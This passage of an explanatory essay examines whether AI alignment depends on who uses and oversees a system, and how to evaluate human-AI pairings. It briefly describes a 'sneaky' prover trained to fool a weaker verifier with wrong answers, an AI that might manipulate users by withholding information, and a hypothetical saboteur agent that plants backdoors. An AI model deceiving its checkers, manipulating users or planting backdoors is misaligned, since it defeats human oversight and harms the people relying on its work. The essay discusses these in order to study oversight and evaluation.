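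Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. Half were just playing, while the others knew a learner would see their route and try to work out which colours were safe. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, although the difference could be due to chance.

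Part of the reason is that only 70% of the people trying to teach behaved more like the pedagogic model than the literal one. In simulations, this lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, which would still have beaten the literal robot. People must therefore also have departed from the model in ways the researchers hadn't identified. Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler robots that people find easier to teach.

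### A reason to expect teaching anyway

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a pedagogic robot is easier to correct. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, A or B, from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, the person adds the third, and the robot adds the last. If the person wants A, she has to put the third block at the side, but if she wants B, she can put it at the side or on top.

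Suppose the robot starts out 30% sure that she wants A. She does want A, so she puts her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have done this half the time. Its confidence in A rises only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%, so it builds B. It would also have built B if she had put the block on top, so she cannot get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this is true whenever the robot's initial confidence in A is below one-third.

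A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have made this clear by putting the block on top. It therefore interprets a block at the side as meaning A, so a person who knows this can get either shape.

We can use this example to compare the two arguments. If 30% of people do want A, the set-up implies these chances of ending up with the right shape:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
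|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 70% | 65% |
| Pedagogic person | 70% | 100% |

Milli and Dragan are right that the pedagogic robot does worst with a literal person. Half of the literal people who want B put their block at the side without meaning anything by it, and get A. But the robot loses only 5 percentage points with literal people and gains 30 with people who teach, so it does better overall if more than one person in seven is teaching.

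This is only one example, and Milli and Dragan's data suggest that real people are less orderly. But it shows that even if the AI adapts, the person may still need to understand it. With the pedagogic robot, everyone can get what they want only if some of them know how the robot will interpret a block.

### Playing chess with a weaker partner

An AI can also adapt to its partner's abilities. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues studied this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), using two kinds of team chess. In one, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak member of the team plays it. In the other, called "hand and brain", the strong member names a type of piece and the weak one chooses a move for a piece of that type.

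The weak partner was Maia, an engine that imitates human players, in this case those at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. The researchers built several strong partners that took Maia's habits into account. Each was paired with Maia and played against a team of Maia and Leela, a superhuman engine that does not account for its partner's weaknesses.

The best adapted engines were better teammates than Leela, even though they were much weaker players on their own. One won 66% of the points in the coin-toss game but 14% when it played Leela one-on-one at ordinary chess. A different engine did best at hand and brain, with 60%, but scored less than 1% against Leela one-on-one.

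Hamade and colleagues traced this to individual moves by measuring how much each one reduced the team's chance of winning. In the coin-toss games, the best adapted engine's moves lowered that chance by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its weak partner's moves lowered it by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. The adapted engine played slightly worse moves but left its partner positions that were much easier to play.

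Part of this advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team, which is no use to someone who wants help with a website. The weak partners were also engines, so the study doesn't show how well people would do.

The adapted engines coped with some new partners. One built for a generic Maia was paired with 23 versions of Maia that imitated particular human players. It was clearly ahead of Leela's team with 18 of them, though its median score was only 53%. But engines trained with Maia lost when their partner was an equally weak engine with a completely different style. An agent that has adapted to typical beginners may likewise fail a beginner who makes unusual mistakes.

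### What easier checking costs

Prover-verifier games adapt an AI's answers to a weaker checker. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a strong model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems for a much smaller model, the verifier. Training alternates between the two:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
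2. The prover receives instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". When helpful, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. When sneaky, it earns one for convincing solutions that are wrong.
3. The new sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so the same trick stops working.

The researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors with these highly optimised solutions as with less optimised ones. Solutions from the helpful prover stayed as easy to judge as before training.

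But training a prover to be easy to check improved its accuracy only half as much as training it only on correctness. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the first method reached 60% correct and the second 80%. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax".

Giving up that much accuracy for legibility may not help the checker much. Out of 100 problems, the legible prover gets 40 wrong and the other prover gets 20 wrong. If people miss wrong solutions twice as often with the other prover, they miss about the same number either way. This comparison is rough because people's errors also included rejecting correct solutions. People with more than 45 seconds to check might benefit more from a clear solution, or might not need one.

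Kim and Lee show that the tax may be avoidable. They trained one model to solve the problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. The solver's answers were right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten versions 56.9%, while a single model trained in roughly Kirchner's way got only 22.3%. But the models were small and old, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also acknowledge that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

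Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explaining how a model reached its answer. A legible solution lets someone check whether the answer is right without knowing how the model works. If the coding agent showed the beginner a list of everyone who could open the customer records, he could spot a stranger on it without being able to predict anything about the agent. Changing the AI can therefore reduce how accurate the person's mental model of it needs to be.

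### Training on what the pair achieves

Most alignment training scores the AI's output. In July 2026, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, proposed scoring what the person and the AI achieve together. The AI would learn to maximise

E[Σ r(x_t, a_t^H, a_t^AI; history)]

where the sum runs over the steps of a job, x_t is the situation at step t, the two a's are what the person and the AI do, and "history" is everything that has happened between them so far. The person's actions include checking and editing, so an agent would lose reward if its confident tone led someone to stop checking too soon.

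Under this objective, an agent might do well to ask the beginner about the customer records even if the question annoys him. Chen and colleagues say that the relevant outcome for a coding assistant is whether the pair produces correct, maintainable code with appropriate human oversight, not just whether the user accepts it.

The proposal came out of a workshop with 70 participants, and nobody has yet shown that it works. It would require records of people working with AI over long periods, which are expensive to collect and mostly belong to companies. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a good outcome, and an unnoticed leak would look like a success.

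Chen and colleagues also discuss the objection that such an AI might learn to change the person. If users get better results when they are more suspicious, the AI could earn reward by making them suspicious, perhaps by withholding information. The researchers respond that this risk is a reason to study these systems carefully. That is fair as a research plan, but a company using the method would need a way to tell whether its AI was teaching its customers or manipulating them.

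### Teaching the person

As ways to help people adapt to AI, Shen and colleagues list AI literacy lessons, training courses and methods for correcting people's mental models. The experiments described earlier had mixed results. Learning how a writing assistant worked didn't help people avoid its mistakes. Practice helped most people in the translation game, but physicians who saw the outcome of every case still came to believe in an AI's meaningless labels.

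A short course might let the beginner practise on the kind of failure he normally never sees. It could give him ten websites, five of them with leaks, and have him decide which to publish before showing him what a stranger could read on each.

None of those experiments changed the AI partway through, so they can't show whether the benefits of training survive an update. The assembly-line game did change it, and its results suggest that users have to relearn any error patterns that an update changes. If it takes 50 jobs to learn an agent's weak spots and the developer replaces the agent every 200 jobs, a user spends a quarter of the time still learning them. Updates can come only months apart, as when Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 before the end of the year.

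Logging out and checking whether you can still open a customer's page is a test that works on any agent's website, so it should stay useful longer than the lesson "This agent leaves customer records open", which may be false next month. The beginner would be wise to focus on tests like that, and on learning enough about privacy to know what to test for. An engineer who works with one agent every day can reasonably learn its habits too.

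### Who is responsible for a bad fit?

If alignment depends on the pairing, a developer whose agent harms people could say that the agent was fine and the users were wrong for it. But the same account also supports blaming the developer, because one who knows that the agent is safe only with people who understand it, and sells it to people who don't, is knowingly creating bad pairings.

Even if a failure came from the pairing, we still have to decide who should have prevented it. Economists who study law often assign responsibility to whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. For products sold to the public, that will usually be the developer. If a million people use the agent, training each of them for an hour takes a million hours, while a single change to its default settings reaches them all. The beginner sees one website that looks fine, but the developer sees failures across many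 customers and decides when to update the model.

Sometimes the user should do more. Construction companies don't expect a crane to be safe with an untrained driver. A tool for professionals can likewise reasonably require training if the developer says so clearly and the buyer can provide it. Some users ignore plain warnings. But a warning helps only people who can act on it. "Review all access permissions before publishing" is useful to the engineer, but the beginner doesn't know how to do it, so in that case the warning mostly protects the developer from complaints.

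The European Union's AI Act already makes safety depend partly on the person. For "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets a place at a school, it divides the work between two parties:

- *The provider*, who develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
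- *The deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Two employers could therefore use identical copies of a recruitment system, and one could break the law by putting an untrained clerk in charge, a case similar to that of the engineer and the beginner with identical copies of the coding agent. The Act treats competent oversight as a condition of safe use, which is all that the weak version of the overseer-relative account claims. The Act doesn't describe the clerk's copy as misaligned.

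These duties don't apply yet. Most would have applied from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Even then, they won't help the music school, because using a coding agent to build a booking website isn't on the high-risk list. If the school is in the EU, data protection law makes it responsible for keeping its customers' details secure, whoever or whatever built the website. The beginner would have to explain the leak to the parents, although the developer was in a much better position to prevent it.

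## What should an alignment evaluation measure if the user matters?

A developer can prevent a leak like the beginner's only by finding the problem before release. Most alignment tests score a model's outputs on fixed inputs, an approach researchers call model-level evaluation. No users take part, so these tests can't reveal a problem that depends on the user.

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that such tests can't support claims about an AI that people are actually using. They describe the behaviour of a system in use as

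B = f(M, S, C)

- M is the model itself.
- S is the scaffolding around it, such as prompts, memory, tools and the interface.
- C is the context, including who uses the system, for what, and who oversees it.

Suppose two clinics use the same model. One shows the model's first answer to each question. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The clinics may get different advice about the same drug, and no test of M alone could reveal that difference. The engineer and the beginner also share M, and perhaps S, but differ in C.

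Vishwarupe and colleagues want anyone who calls a system aligned to say at which of four levels they gathered their evidence:

| Level | What it covers | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | What training did to the model | Whether the developer trained it to protect personal data |
| Response | Outputs for fixed inputs | Whether its code for a standard request leaks records |
| Interaction | How it takes part in a conversation | Whether it asks who may read the records |
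| Deployment | The whole system in use | How many leaks reach the school's customers |

Model-level evaluation, in the broad sense used here, covers the first two rows.

They hold that evidence from one level is enough for claims at that level, but gives only an upper bound for the levels above. The first claim is sensible, but the second can't be right in general, because the clinic that adds questions presumably gets better advice than the bare model would give, and an engineer who corrects her agent ends up with a safer website than the one the agent built.

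### What sixteen benchmarks leave out

Two trained coders, neither an author of the paper, rated how fully 16 existing benchmarks measure eight aspects of interaction. A benchmark got 0 for ignoring an aspect, 1 for covering it partly and 2 for explicitly measuring it.

All 16 got 0 for whether a model helps its user check the output, for example by citing sources or stating what it is unsure of. Fifteen got 0 for whether the user can steer how the model does the work. τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools under a company's policies, got 1.

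Taking prompts from real conversations doesn't solve this. Chatbot Arena, where people chat with models and vote for the better one, received some credit on four of the eight aspects. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena but scores single answers, and it received credit on only one.

Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that their eight aspects come mostly from research on human-computer interaction and that other researchers would have chosen differently. They also looked only at benchmarks. One-off experiments do measure whether people can check an AI's work. For example, Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution to a math problem. But developers don't routinely run those experiments on new models.

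### One prompt, three models

The same paper reports a test of how much scaffolding changes a model's behaviour. The researchers gave three models 15 questions about medicine, law and technology, each under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. One set was plain, and the other three told the model either to ask for missing information first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence, its assumptions and how the user could check the answer. Coders who didn't know which instructions the model had received then rated each transcript.

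These are the average ratings, from 0 to 2, for helping the user check the answer, on the 12 questions that left out important information:

| | Plain instructions | Instructions to support checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The instructions to support checking raised Claude to the top rating on every question but made no difference to GPT-4o. Llama did worse with them, although its ratings did not differ significantly across the four sets of instructions. Each figure is based on only 12 transcripts, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the contrast between Claude and GPT-4o is large. A company whose scaffolding works well with one model shouldn't assume it will work as well with another.

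No real users took part. The coders judged whether an answer contained help with checking, not whether the help worked. Such help can backfire, as it may have done with the dermatology physicians who gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support the system's mistake. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a follow-up in which people would work under all four sets of instructions. It would measure, among other things, whether people's trust matches the system's real error rate. That would be a clear improvement, though it would vary the scaffolding and not the kind of user.

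### The same models, alone and with the public

The clearest evidence that a model's score can differ from its users' results comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios to act out, such as a student getting a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

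The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
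| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often, but had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

Some of the loss came from what people told the models. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache started, and GPT-4o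 could have too, so the user wasn't solely to blame.

Participants also often left the model's correct suggestions out of their final answers. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of conversations, but in only about a third of final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were right, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

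The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one relevant condition. This favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. They were also acting out a written scenario for £2.25, and might have tried harder if they had actually been ill.

The trial ran from August to October 2024 and used models from that year. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. A model that routinely asked the right follow-up questions might remove much of the first loss.

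Ordinary tests would not have predicted these results. The models did well on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o instructed to play a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their answers also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none.

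The simulation also did not reliably show which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients were 10 percentage points more accurate at choosing what to do, real people were only about 2 to 3 points more accurate. For naming conditions, simulated patients' accuracy had no relationship to real people's.

### How good is someone with an AI?

Bean and colleagues' trial compares models with the people using them, but an evaluation that takes the user into account also has to separate the person's contribution from the AI's. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. An evaluator who ran only one of these comparisons could therefore call the same pairing a success or a failure, depending on which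 one they chose.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) collected all three kinds of result for 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. People sometimes gave the models incomplete questions, which reduced GPT-4o's advantage. They also sometimes noticed mistakes, and Llama made more of them.

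Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, go a step further and estimate each person's ability to work with an AI. They use item response theory, which exam designers use to separate how able a student is from how hard the questions are. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Riedl and Weidmann estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with an AI. In their model, someone whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of getting it right, and someone whose ability is one point higher than the difficulty has a 73% chance. Two people who are equally good alone may gain different amounts from the AI, and the method accounts for whether one of them got easier questions.

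They applied this to 667 people who used the same two models. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. People who did well alone still did best overall, but those who did badly alone gained the most. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, which Riedl co-wrote, people also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, which they can't have done just by copying its answers.

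This is good evidence that people differ in how well they work with an AI, but it doesn't show that particular people suit particular models. Someone who does well with GPT-4o may be good with AI in general or may just suit GPT-4o. The same paper notes that researchers can't isolate the pairing's contribution when each person has worked with only one AI.

### Splitting a result into four parts

Psychologists who study relationships have the same problem. If Ann trusts Ben, it may be because everyone in their group trusts everyone, because Ann is trusting, because Ben is trustworthy, or because of something between the two of them. The *Social Relations Model* is a statistical method for separating these explanations. An evaluation of AI could split its results in a similar way:

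result = overall mean + model effect + user effect + interaction effect

We can try this on the invented figures for the two coding agents. The engineer missed 20 failures with agent A and 24 with agent B, while the beginner missed 80 and 30, so the overall mean is 38.5. The two users missed an average of 50 failures with agent A and 27 with agent B, so each agent's average is 11.5 from the mean. The engineer missed 22 on average and the beginner 55, so each user's average is 16.5 from the mean. The interaction effect is what remains of each figure after accounting for the overall mean, the agent and the user.

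| | Mean | Model | User | Interaction | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with A | 38.5 | +11.5 | −16.5 | −13.5 | 20 |
| Engineer with B | 38.5 | −11.5 | −16.5 | +13.5 | 24 |
| Beginner with A | 38.5 | +11.5 | +16.5 | +13.5 | 80 |
| Beginner with B | 38.5 | −11.5 | +16.5 | −13.5 | 30 |

Without the interaction effect, the engineer would miss 33.5 failures with A and 10.5 with B, and the beginner would miss 66.5 with A and 43.5 with B. Both would miss 23 fewer failures with B. A larger user effect wouldn't change that, because it changes a person's results with A and B by the same amount. The ranking reverses only because the interaction effect (13.5) is larger than the model effect (11.5).

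Several studies have found that experts do better than novices with an AI, but that doesn't by itself show that models need to be matched to users. If experts did better by the same amount with every model, a single ranking of models would suit everybody. To learn whether the best model depends on the user, researchers have to test at least two models with at least two kinds of user.

Even then, an interaction effect can come from the choice of scale. Suppose one agent fails 100 times and another 20 times, and the engineer catches half of each agent's failures while the beginner catches none. The engineer misses 50 and 10, and the beginner misses 100 and 20. The difference between the agents is 40 for the engineer and 80 for the beginner, which is an interaction if we compare differences, but the ratio is five to one for both, so there is no interaction if we compare ratios. A reversal, where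 the engineer really does better with one agent and the beginner with the other, is stronger evidence because no change of scale can make the same agent better for both.

This makes the question of whether alignment belongs to a model or a pairing partly statistical. Counting uncaught failures can't settle the whole question, because it doesn't measure what an agent was trying to do. For example, the saboteur with the predictable backdoor would score very well when paired with the engineer.

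### A test with four groups of users

A developer could measure these effects for a new coding agent by comparing it with the previous version. The developer would recruit people with both domain expertise and AI familiarity, people with only one, and people with neither.

Nobody outside the company is familiar with an agent before its release, so the developer would have to create that familiarity. It could randomly choose half the participants, give them 30 practice jobs with the agent they will be using, and tell them how each job turned out. Because the choice is random, the two halves should otherwise be alike. The developer can't assign domain expertise at random, because expertise takes years to acquire.

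The test itself would have three parts:

1. *Prediction.* Before each job, participants say how likely the agent is to do it correctly and to respect a constraint, such as leaving the file of passwords alone. The Brier score then measures how good their predictions were. Comparing people with and without practice would also show how they generalize from jobs they have seen to new ones.
2. *Checking.* Participants see the finished work and can accept it, correct it or reject it. The testers know where the faults are. They count the faults each person misses and also the good work each person rejects.
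3. *Reporting by group.* The developer publishes the results for each group with each agent, with serious faults listed separately from trivial ones.

Participants should all see the same recorded work in some jobs and write their own instructions in others. Comparing the two would show how much of the engineers' advantage comes from catching mistakes and how much comes from their instructions.

The test could also produce evidence against the overseer-relative account, which implies that people who predict an agent better will catch more of its mistakes. If people with equal domain expertise caught equally many mistakes no matter how well they predicted the agent, the account's emphasis on mental models would look misplaced.

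Results by group would also be more useful than one average, because each company could work out the average for its own mix of users. In the invented example, agent A would have the better average only if more than about 93% of a company's users were engineers.

### Rare failures and large samples

Proving a small reversal would be difficult. The engineer misses 20 failures per 1,000 tasks with agent A and 24 with agent B. Researchers would need to watch engineers do more than 20,000 tasks with each agent to have a good chance of detecting that difference directly.

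It is cheaper to measure the two parts of the result separately:

uncaught failures = failures × share of failures missed

The developer can estimate the number of failures by running the agent thousands of times without users. It then needs people only to estimate the share of failures they miss, and can show them work selected to contain many faults. Multiplying the two estimates gives the number of failures a user would miss, which for the engineer with agent A would be 100 × 20% = 20.

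The drawback is that people who find a fault in every other website will probably look harder than people who find a fault in one out of ten, so the test would make users seem more careful than they are. If this affects both agents about equally, the ranking may still be right, but the developer shouldn't present the totals as a forecast.

Measuring an interaction also takes more participants than measuring an average. With equal groups, it takes about four times as many people to estimate how much the gap between two agents differs between engineers and beginners as it does to estimate the average gap with the same precision.

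### Cost, repeatability and changing users

Testing with members of the public is fairly cheap. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, not counting the doctors, the software and the researchers' own time. Engineers would cost far more. Paying 400 of them £100 an hour for a two-hour test would cost £80,000, which is a lot for a university but not for a leading AI company.

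Time may be a bigger problem. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks, but their paper appeared about 16 months later, when people had moved on to newer models. A developer that ran its own test before release wouldn't have to wait for a journal, but it would have to delay each release by a few weeks or test with fewer people.

A stronger objection is that model-level tests are easy to repeat and compare, while every group of users is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that comparisons between companies matter, but think current practice often prioritizes them over measuring the right thing. They suggest everyone use the same fixed scaffolding. Companies would also have to recruit users by the same rules, for example by defining a beginner as someone who has never written a program. As in drug trials, results would still vary from sample to sample, and the remedy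 is to recruit enough participants and publish a plan in advance.

Simulated users would make repetition easy, but the evidence on them is mostly discouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 simulators. The simulated users gave consistently more positive feedback, and a more capable model wasn't necessarily a more realistic user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were also least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, which is a serious fault in a test meant to find out which users a model fails.

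Training simulated users on real conversations may make them more realistic. When Chang and colleagues tried it, the correlation between simulated and real results rose by more than 20 points on questions left out of the training. But those conversations were with particular models, and people may talk to the next model differently. For now, developers could reasonably use simulated users to look for problems, and real users to support any claim that a model is safe for beginners.

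Users also change, so an average for "our users" goes out of date even if the model stays the same. Someone who overlooks leaks this year may know to look for them next year. Results by group should last longer, because the developer can test new participants who fit the same definitions each time and separately update its estimate of how many customers belong to each group.

### What to test without users

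Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to test for with real people. If an agent does something terrible once in 10,000 jobs, a company needs to run about 30,000 jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It can run that many automatically in a simulated environment. A test with participants doing ten jobs each would need 3,000 people, and would expose them and others to the behaviour the company was worried about. The attack on the software maintainer in AISI's exercise shows what can go wrong when a test has access to the real world.

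Model-level tests are also better for checking whether a model treats people differently. Researchers can change only the description of the person asking a question, as Yousefi and colleagues did, whereas real users would word the question differently too. Researchers also don't need users to compute the compatibility score that Bansal and colleagues proposed for updates.

Good results with users shouldn't cancel out bad results from these tests. A developer that reported only the engineer's results with the saboteur would be hiding the most important fact about the saboteur, which is that it plants backdoors.

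Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a reporting template that would keep such findings separate. Its six entries include the level of the claim, the evidence from each kind of test, the scaffolding and the users, and it allows "not measured" as an entry. For the coding agent, an honest evaluator might report that it showed no severe misconduct in 30,000 simulated jobs, that people who had never programmed missed 30 faults per 1,000 websites, and that nobody had measured how people do after a year of using it.
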